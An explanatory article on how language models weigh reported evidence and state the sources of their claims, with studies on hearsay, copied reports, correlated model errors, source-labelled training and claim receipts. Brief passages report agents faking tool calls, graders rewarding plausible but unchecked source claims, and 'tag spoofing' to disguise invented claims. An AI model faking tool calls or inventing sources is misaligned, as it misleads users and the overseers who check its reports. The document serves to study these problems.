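| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |

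The last column is odd because a model that merely trusted the speaker less should still shift its estimate in the same direction, only by less. Jhang suggests that people often say "someone said" when they doubt a claim, so models may have learned to take the phrase as a hint that the claim is false. Or a model may reason about why anybody would say such a thing. In one item about two college football players, the added information was that all the players were 10 years old. A Gemma 4 model's estimate fell from 80% to 0% when this was stated as fact, but rose to 100% when it was presented as something someone had said.

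Noise could also produce some of the reversals. When Jhang asked OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B the same question twice, their answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. Noise of that size reverses the direction of an estimate more often when the real movement is smaller. Noise is a less likely explanation for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose answers differed by only about 2 points.

### How large should the discount be?

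The study can't show whether any model discounted reports too much or too little. The people who labelled the sentences recorded only which way each one should move the estimate, and Jhang had no human estimates to compare with the models'. The prompt also doesn't identify "someone", and the right discount depends on who is speaking.

A report's **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly it supports a claim. It is the probability that the speaker would make the report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would make it if the claim were false. Suppose Priya would report a pump alarm 80% of the time when one was sounding and 20% when none was. Her report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she were equally likely to report an alarm either way, the ratio would be 1 and her report would be no evidence of an alarm. The models in the table cut their movement by roughly 5%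 to 25%, which is too little for a known liar and may be too much for a careful eyewitness.

Another problem is that the study compares a report with a guaranteed fact, since "Here is something else you learned" presents the sentence to the model as true. The study also used only one phrase for reports.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of presenting a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. Across 16 models, "According to the World Factbook" produced agreement significantly more often than the average phrasing, and "My brother believes" significantly less often. "I've heard that" did not differ significantly from the average. But the models had already answered these questions correctly without the claims, so the experiment shows which phrasings override what a model can recall. It doesn't cover cases where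 the model has no answer to recall, such as when the nurse's assistant reads about an unfamiliar drug.

### A Turkish suffix that follows trust

Turkish past-tense verbs offer a test that doesn't depend on stated probabilities, because speakers choose between two evidential endings. Grammars traditionally assign *-DI* to what the speaker witnessed or firmly vouches for, and *-mIş* to what the speaker inferred or heard. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both sources are secondhand, so if the endings marked only the kind of source, people should have used each ending at the same rate after both.

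They didn't. After trusted sources, people used *-DI* in 67.7% of the completions that had either ending, compared with 51.8% after untrusted ones. Karakaş and Şimşek then gave ten models 200 sentences of this kind with three different prompts. Some results came close to the human pattern and others reversed it:

| Who answered | *-DI* after trusted sources | *-DI* after untrusted sources | Difference (points) |
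|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers, filling the gap | 67.7% | 51.8% | 15.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, filling the gap | 98.5% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to use the past tense | 97.9% | 84.5% | 13.4 |
| Turkish Gemma 2 9B, choosing between two words | 60.0% | 44.0% | 16.0 |
| Orbita, filling the gap | 67.5% | 81.5% | −14.0 |

Most of the other models showed no clear effect, and several used one ending almost regardless of the source. When the models had to choose between two words, none of the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of models.

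The gap between people and models is a little narrower than this suggests. Karakaş and Şimşek also scored the two-word choices, counting *-DI* as correct after a trusted source and *-mIş* as correct after an untrusted one. Nearly all the models scored between 50% and 58%, close to guessing. But the people's completions would score only 58% by the same rule, because trust in the source influences a speaker's choice but doesn't determine it. The human result also comes from 3,000 completions, while each model had only 100 sentences of each kind, too few to detect a modest shift reliably. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against them. Orbita, for example, reversed the human pattern with one prompt and leaned towards it with the other two. All ten models were fairly small, and a leading assistant might do better.

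### Reliable sources and popular ones

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and named a source for each table. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured the user's version over the government's. When the researchers named two users above a single table, the models still favoured the government's version. Someone counting sources would do the opposite, because two users might be separate sources, but a second copy from the same user adds none. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training a small Gemma model further and adding a prompt about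 credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested finer distinctions than that between a government agency and a stranger, using 132 news sites whose reliability other researchers had rated. A model answered a numerical question, read that a site gave a different answer, and then answered again. Over almost 670,000 trials with 13 models, the size of the change in the answer had a correlation of only about 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at telling helpful claims from misleading ones, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

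The models had some idea of which sites were reliable. When the prompt asked them to rate the sites first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the researchers' ratings. Even with this prompt, the correlation between actual reliability and the size of the change reached only 0.089.

The models had only a user's word for what the site said. To check whether this mattered, Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's answer, and the results were similar.

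### One report in three newspapers

Losing track of sources does the most damage when someone has to add reports together. Odds make the sum easy:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three newspapers then print that report without checking it. Because they would have printed it whether or not it was true, their articles add no evidence beyond the original report, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reader who mistakes the articles for three independent reports multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 and arrives at 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

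This kind of copying is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, and showed them identical reports from invented outlets. These are the shares of false claims that the models accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that all come from one wire story |
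|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated the copies as confirmation even when instructed not to in the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but seems to have overcorrected. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so the note should have returned the model to about 64%, not zero. Part of the drop came from forcing it to choose between true and false. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of the claims with a single report.

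Writing a note like this requires knowing where the reports came from, and rewording hides that. When three models each rewrote 200 articles, a program that detects copies by comparing text missed every rewrite. An assistant that paraphrases its sources can therefore turn one report into several that look independent.

Counting each source once isn't always right either. Three readings from the same laboratory share some errors but not others, so the second and third still add something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out how much for reports that are each right 65% of the time, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. If three reports from one source agree, their value depends on how closely the accuracy of one tracks that of another:

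| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | Independent reports they are worth | Odds they support, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Shao and colleagues told models to count only the first report from each source. When the reports were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases, and this moved their estimates further from the correct probability because the reports they ignored were real evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the reports were uncorrelated, but improved them when the reports were copies.

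### What is agreement between models worth?

If the nurse doubts that the usual dose is 15 mg per kg, she might ask three other chatbots. Suppose they all agree, but each learned the figure from websites that copied one handbook. Their agreement is then like that of the three newspaper articles, and supports the figure 4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. She can't tell this from their answers, which may be worded differently and sound independent.

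Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

A standard formula estimates how many independent answers *N* correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the correlation between any two:

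effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from one model and reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. Even at 0.53, a thousand answers provide less evidence than two independent ones. The lawyer who asks a chatbot the same question a thousand times learns how consistent it is, but very little more about whether it is right.

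Different models should share fewer errors, but it isn't clear how much choosing them from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, did not find models from the same family distinguishably more alike than others. Shared training text is an obvious explanation for such errors, but that study couldn't separate its effect from that of the questions themselves, which can mislead even models trained on entirely different text.

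*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system modelled on the way Islamic scholars grade the chains of people who passed on a saying. The system does not count two chains as corroboration if they share an original source or pass through the same family of models. This rule blocked the obvious false confirmations in a handful of tests, too few to show how reliable it is. The system would still count two chatbots from rival companies as independent if it had no record that both had learned the dose from the same handbook. The nurse would do better to check a current drug reference than to ask a fourth chatbot.

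## How could a model be trained to state its grounds, and how would one test it?

Developers can train a model to name the source of a claim, or have the software around the model record the sources. Training has worked in narrow experiments, mostly with small models and invented facts. Even there, it is often unclear whether a model learned where a claim came from or only what each source usually sounds like. Records are more dependable, but they cover only documents and tools. A record could show the nurse that the patient's file lists 70 kg and that the assistant received the file, but not whether the assistant learned 15 mg per kg from a handbook or a forum.

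### Labelling the training text

Ordinary training doesn't record which page a fact came from, so one remedy is to write a label into each page. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with a model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about several people and carried its own label. The model trained on all the documents, then practised answering questions about half of them and citing the right label. The researchers tested it on the other half.

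When the model answered correctly, it named the right document first 47.3% of the time. The software allowed only existing document labels, but there were so many that a blind guess would almost never be right. Guessing from surnames doesn't seem to explain the result either, although the labels contained their first letters, such as "joh" for Lora Johnston. The labels the model considered for two people with the same surname hardly overlapped, and it still scored 39.8% when the researchers replaced the labels with random eight-digit numbers.

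A single label at the start or end of a document didn't teach the model to cite documents it hadn't practised on. Repeating the label after every sentence did, but this made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A single label at the end also worked if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before naming it. Khalifa and colleagues made the task easier by putting each fact in only one document. A drug's usual dose might appear on thousands of pages, and then no single label would be right.

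Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, label whole datasets instead. Their system, DebugLM, trains on each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises the combined error:

total error = error on ordinary examples + β × error on tagged examples

The number β sets how much the tags count. After training, the model answers normally unless a developer adds the marker, in which case it also names a dataset. Mo and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion weights on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous science. They compared the models' tags with the guesses of outside methods:

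| Who names the dataset | Correct for Llama-3-8B's answers | Correct for Qwen-3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| A small classifier trained on the same datasets | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| A program that measures word overlap | 94.4% | 94.2% |

The models' tags are accurate, but an outsider did slightly better. A medical answer looks medical, so an outsider can guess which dataset the model learned it from without access to the model's memory.

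Mo and colleagues cite harder tests as evidence that the models learned more than style. When the models had to answer with a single letter, their tags stayed accurate while the outside methods did much worse. But the outside methods had only that letter to work from, while the models had also read the question. The models also named the right dataset for every newly written question about the invented authors, but all of those questions had the same correct tag, so recognising the subject would have been enough. When each question had two sources, the models named both at least once in ten attempts over 99% of the time, although they answered only 21% to 30% of the questions correctly.

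The nurse would want the assistant to distinguish a handbook from a forum when both discuss the same drug, but none of these tests compares different sources on the same subject. Mo and colleagues also warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone trains a model to give false tags so that invented claims look trustworthy.

### Teaching a model that a text is fiction

It is little use for a model to know that a claim came from a novel if it also believes the claim. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that models can come to believe fictional claims even when the training text strongly warns that they are untrue. In earlier work, Harry Mayne and colleagues trained models on thousands of documents saying that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a statement that the story was untrue, but the models came to believe it anyway. In Penman's tests,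 models trained on documents with such warnings identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Models have no trouble with the same warnings when they appear in the context rather than in the training data.

Penman changes the training procedure instead of the text. After each example, training calculates a small adjustment to the model's weights. Penman built a module, called Goggles, that reads this adjustment and adds a correction. To train the module, Penman collected answers from a copy of the model that had been told the documents were fictional. The module then learned corrections that would make a model trained on the documents give similar answers without being told they were fictional. Penman then froze the module and used it on new documents.

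Models trained through Goggles identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, although these documents contained no warnings. They could also still reproduce the content. For example, a model could describe an invented polymer's strength and add that neither the polymer nor its discoverer exists. A simpler method, which trains the model directly on the informed copy's answers, did at least as well in the two cases where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions for each subject.

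A second version of the module taught the model to attribute the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When every question raised the false claim, the model named Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim. On a more varied set of questions, it did so in 10%. It never mentioned Redwood in answers to neutral questions. This is roughly what a reader would want, since people don't name a source in every sentence.

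But Penman had made up the Redwood attribution for the experiment. The model learned the origin the developer supplied, and it would have learned a false one just as readily. The developer also has to know in advance which documents are fictional. Each new label requires training a new module, which took about 190 hours of computing on specialised chips. Penman tested only one model, with 8 billion weights, and it failed to learn the label when it learned more slowly than it had during the module's training.

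### Practising accurate reports

Training can also target the report itself. Plunkett and colleagues had trained models to choose flats and fridges for invented clients. They then gave the models examples of accurate reports about half of these clients, tested the models on the other half, swapped the halves and averaged the results. This training raised the correlation between reported and actual preference weights from about 0.5 to about 0.75. The highest correlation they had seen for people was about 0.80.

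The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers hadn't taught, such as which cereal the models thought Jean Valjean would like. For 100 new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is encouraging, because a method that worked only on taught preferences would have little practical use. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about Jean Valjean could shape both the choices and the reports, so an outside model might predict them nearly as well.

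To give a model examples of accurate reports, developers must know which reports are accurate. Plunkett and colleagues knew because they had chosen the preferences. Zhou and colleagues trained small models to report when a user's suggestion had changed their answer, and they could identify those cases because they had also run each question without the suggestion. For most of an assistant's assertions, developers don't know the true source, and they may be tempted to reward reports that only look right.

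### How rewards can teach plausible sources

A grader that can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished may reward the claim, and the same can happen when an assistant reports its sources. Suppose a grader prefers "The standard paediatric handbook gives 15 mg per kg" to "I remember the figure but can't say where it comes from", and never checks the handbook. Training then makes the assistant name handbooks more often without making it any better at identifying where its figures come from.

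Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, turn this into a proof. They imagine a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded:

1. In one world the study exists and the model's summary of it may be right. In the other there is no such study, and the honest response is to decline to answer.
2. The model writes the same plausible summary in both worlds, and checking it costs more than the grader can spend.
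3. The grader therefore sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward.
4. Training adjusts the model by what the grader rewards, so it makes the same adjustment in both worlds.
5. The model can't learn from these rewards to answer in one world and decline in the other.

Adding a second grader doesn't help if it reads only the same text. But the proof depends on step 2. If the grader can look up the study or open a log in even a fraction of cases, the rewards can differ. So the result supports rewarding source reports only where someone can check them. It doesn't show that models can't be trained to give such reports.

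A model's confidence is a poor substitute for checking its answers. Mason and Anand asked four small open models how sure they were of their answers, and the models reported more confidence in invented answers than in correct ones. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from invented ones and 1 means it does so perfectly, the models scored 0.28 to 0.36. The researchers also measured how spread out each model's next-word probabilities were. A wide spread usually indicated an invented answer, but the pattern reversed for citations. The spread was narrow for fake references, probably because the format is easy to imitate, and wider for the details of real ones.

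A limited number of checks can still be useful. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, the models' responses were acceptable 75.8% of the time without any checking. When the researchers checked 30% of the responses and replaced the fabrications they found with a refusal, the result depended on how they chose what to check:

| How they chose which responses to check | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
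| Longest first | 87.6% |
| Widest spread of probabilities first | 90.2% |
| The same, but looking up references for questions about citations | 91.8% |

### Tying claims to a record

A record kept by ordinary software doesn't depend on what the model has learned to say. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, attach a receipt to each claim in an agent's answer. The receipt records the claim's exact position in the answer, the passage the agent cites, the version of the document, and the sequence of steps that led to the answer. It also contains a digital fingerprint calculated from all of these, which changes if any of them changes.

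The fingerprint matters because a citation and a log can both be genuine and still not belong together. For instance, someone could take a real citation from yesterday's answer about one patient and attach it to today's answer about another. When Hu and colleagues moved claims between answers in this way, separate records caught few of the swaps:

| What the software keeps | Swapped claims caught |
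|---|---|
| A citation and a separate log | 18.0% |
| The same, with a shared run number | 22.7% |
| One receipt that ties everything together | 99.2% |

Across all the kinds of swap they tried, the receipts caught 1,275 out of 1,280.

A valid receipt doesn't make a claim true. In one test, the system gave the title of the top-ranked document as its answer. Every receipt was valid, but only about 8% of the 128 answers matched the answer key. A valid receipt also doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. A check that counted shared words accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims. A stricter check, which also compared numbers and names and looked for contradictions, accepted none of those 11, but it accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims in a larger set and 9.4% when the errors were of a new kind.

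It therefore makes sense to divide the checking. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software checks claims about tool use against the log, such as whether the agent called a tool, what it asked for and in what order. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model, which sees the claim and the cited source but not the earlier conversation. Software could confirm from the log that the nurse's assistant queried the interaction database, but a person or a model would still have to read the result to confirm that it listed no dangerous interaction.

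Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite a study in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model hadn't relied on the passage it cited. Logs can mislead too. In 118 of 221 selected cases from their own system, which their company develops, the software had cut the text containing the answer before it reached the model. A log of retrieved documents would have listed sources whose relevant part the model never received, so the log has to record what entered the context.

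Ozturk and Aydiner also require a record to show when a measurement is unavailable and why, instead of filling the gap with a zero or a default score. A source report needs the same option, because a model that must choose between "file" and "handbook" will sometimes name one without grounds.

The receipts are reliable only if the recorder is trustworthy. Agents have been caught faking tool calls, so the recorder has to be somewhere the agent can't write to.

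### A label that the model can ignore

Even correct labels may not protect a model from a bad source. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, ran a small pilot with 32 invented cases, such as whether someone had given permission to share information. The model read the person's own statement and then up to five copies of an assistant's summary that contradicted it. In one version of the test, labels identified each record's source and marked every summary as derived from the original statement. The model answered each question twice, with the answer options in a different order, so the highest possible score was 64:

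| What the model received | No summary | One summary | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without source labels | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Records with source labels | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Labelled records, with summaries removed beforehand | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The labels helped at first, but with five contradictory copies the score fell to 32, no better than guessing. The last row couldn't have changed, because removing the summaries left the model with the same text each time.

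This is weak evidence about today's assistants. The model had only half a billion weights, and even with labels and no summaries, changing the order of the options changed its answer in 19 of the 32 cases. The practical suggestion still seems sound. If a record is labeled as a copy or a summary, software can leave it out instead of relying on the model to discount it. But Alpay and Alpay assumed that the labels were correct, and a filter that relies on a wrong label could remove the original statement and keep the summary.

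### Building a test with known sources

Records can show whether a model was given a document or used a tool. If neither happened, the claim came from the model's weights or its own reasoning, and the records can't show which. A test of whether a model reports its sources correctly should cover all four sources, and the researchers need to know the true source of each claim. The safest way to know it is to choose the source themselves.

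They could invent several hundred drugs and assign each at random to one of four groups. Every drug has a usual dose in mg per kg, and every question asks for the total for a 70 kg patient:

| True source | What the training text gives | What the model has while answering |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | the total for 70 kg, but not the rate | the question |
| Computed | the rate, but no totals | the question |
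| Read | nothing about the drug | a document that gives the total |
| Looked up | nothing about the drug | a database that logs every request |

The model gives the total and then says where it came from, or says that it doesn't know. An answer of 1,050 mg looks the same in every group, and because the researchers assigned the drugs at random, neither the drug's name nor the size of the dose reveals the source. The DebugLM tests lacked this control.

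The researchers should confirm that the model can't answer any of the questions before training. If the facts were real, they would have to search the training text, as Gu and colleagues did for nanochat, and a search for exact wording can miss a paraphrase. They should also change the patient's weight for the computed drugs to check that the model can calculate a total it has never seen.

Some trials should include traps, such as a database that fails to respond or a document that describes a different drug. A model that reports "I looked it up" just because a database was available would get these trials wrong.

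The researchers also have to decide whether the model may write out its working. If it does, anyone can see the multiplication, and the model can correctly report "computed" just by reading what it wrote. That report would still be useful to the nurse, but it wouldn't show that the model knows anything about itself that she doesn't. Running the test with and without written working would distinguish reports that depend on reading it from reports that don't.

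### Scoring the reports

Suppose the researchers look only at recalled and computed claims, with 100 of each, and get these invented results:

| True source | Model says "computed" | Model says "recalled" |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | 90 | 10 |
| Recalled | 40 | 60 |

The model correctly labels 90% of the computed claims and 60% of the recalled ones, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, where guessing would score 50%.

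Now suppose an outside reader sees the same questions and answers and scores 72%. The model's access to itself then adds very little:

gain from self-access = model's score − outside reader's score = 75% − 72% = 3 points

The reader should be a closely related model that has practised on the same labelled examples, as in any test of privileged access. Singh and colleagues, whose simple classifiers matched models' self-reports in one study, also re-examined a study in which models predicted labels calculated from their own internal activity. When the researchers scrambled the labels used to define the measurement, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. This suggests that the models had been relying on the text.

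In the test with invented drugs, an outside reader ought to score about 50%. A score of 72% would mean that something in the text reveals the source. Perhaps the model makes more arithmetic mistakes in the computed answers, or phrases them differently. The researchers could then keep only the answers that look alike and score both the reader and the model again. If the model's score fell to about 50% along with the reader's, the model had probably been using the same clues. If the model stayed at 75% while the reader fell to 50%, the model would have a 25-point advantage.

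A gain of 3 points could also be luck. With 200 claims, it means the model got 150 right and the reader 144. If they disagreed on 30 claims, the model was right on 18 of those and the reader on 12, and tossing a coin 30 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. Reliably detecting a real gain of 3 points would take about 1,300 claims at the same rate of disagreement.

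The nurse also can't tell from the 75% figure how far to trust a particular label. In this test, the model said "computed" 130 times and was right 90 times, or 69%. But an assistant may recall far more than it computes. Suppose that 900 of its next 1,000 claims are recalled and 100 are computed. With the same error rates, it would label 450 claims "computed" and be right about only 90 of them, or 20%. Its "recalled" labels would be right 98% of the time. Researchers should report the results for each label, and for a mixture of claims like the one people will see.

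### Does the report follow the source?

A model could pass this test by learning something specific to invented drugs. The researchers should train it on doses and test it on other subjects, such as railway timetables and currency conversions, with new wording and a different kind of calculation. They should publish the results for each subject separately, because the average could be good even if the labels for one subject are no better than guesses.

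The report should also depend on the real source. One way to test this is to train two copies of the model on the same text, except that for each drug one copy learns the total and the other learns the rate. Both copies then get the same question and, ideally, give the same answer. Only the source differs, so their labels should differ too. Suppose that for 100 drugs, the copies give the right pair of labels 60 times, the same label 35 times, and the reversed pair 5 times. If the labels didn't depend on the source, the right and reversed pairs should be about equally common, so 60 against 5 would be strong evidence that the source affects the report.

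Documents and tools allow simpler changes. Researchers can alter a number in a file and see whether the answer changes with it. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this five times, and the answer matched the new value each time. That is promising, but five trials are far too few. Researchers can also block a database request without telling the model and see whether its answer still includes "I checked". Rewording the question should not change the label. If researchers can edit the model's internal activity, they can also find out which stored information the report depends on, as in the cache experiments.

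### What marking every sentence costs

Hu and colleagues needed only about two thousandths of a second per answer to create a receipt, check it and check it again from storage, but source notes take the reader much longer. If the assistant writes 40 sentences and adds an eight-word source note to each, the nurse has 320 more words to read, which takes over a minute. She may soon stop reading the notes and miss the one that matters.

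The notes could also make her careless. Ozturk and Aydiner point to research showing that people rely too much on automated output that seems plausible, and also reject sound advice from machines. A trial with nurses could measure both. They would check replies containing planted errors. Some replies would have no source notes, some would have a note on every sentence, and some would have notes on only a few sentences. The researchers would count the errors the nurses caught and the correct claims they rejected, and measure how long they took.

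Some of the notes should be wrong, as they would be in practice. Suppose nurses catch 10 of 20 errors without notes, 13 with correct notes and 6 with wrong notes. If the notes are right 75% of the time, nurses would catch an average of 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 6 = 11.25 errors, barely more than without notes. If the notes were right less than 57% of the time, nurses would catch fewer errors with them than without them.

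Fewer notes may work better. A link to the file could replace the note about the patient's weight, and a link to the log the one about the database. The nurse can do the multiplication herself. The claim about the usual dose most needs a note, because it is the only one of the four that she can't check against anything the assistant was given, calculated or did.
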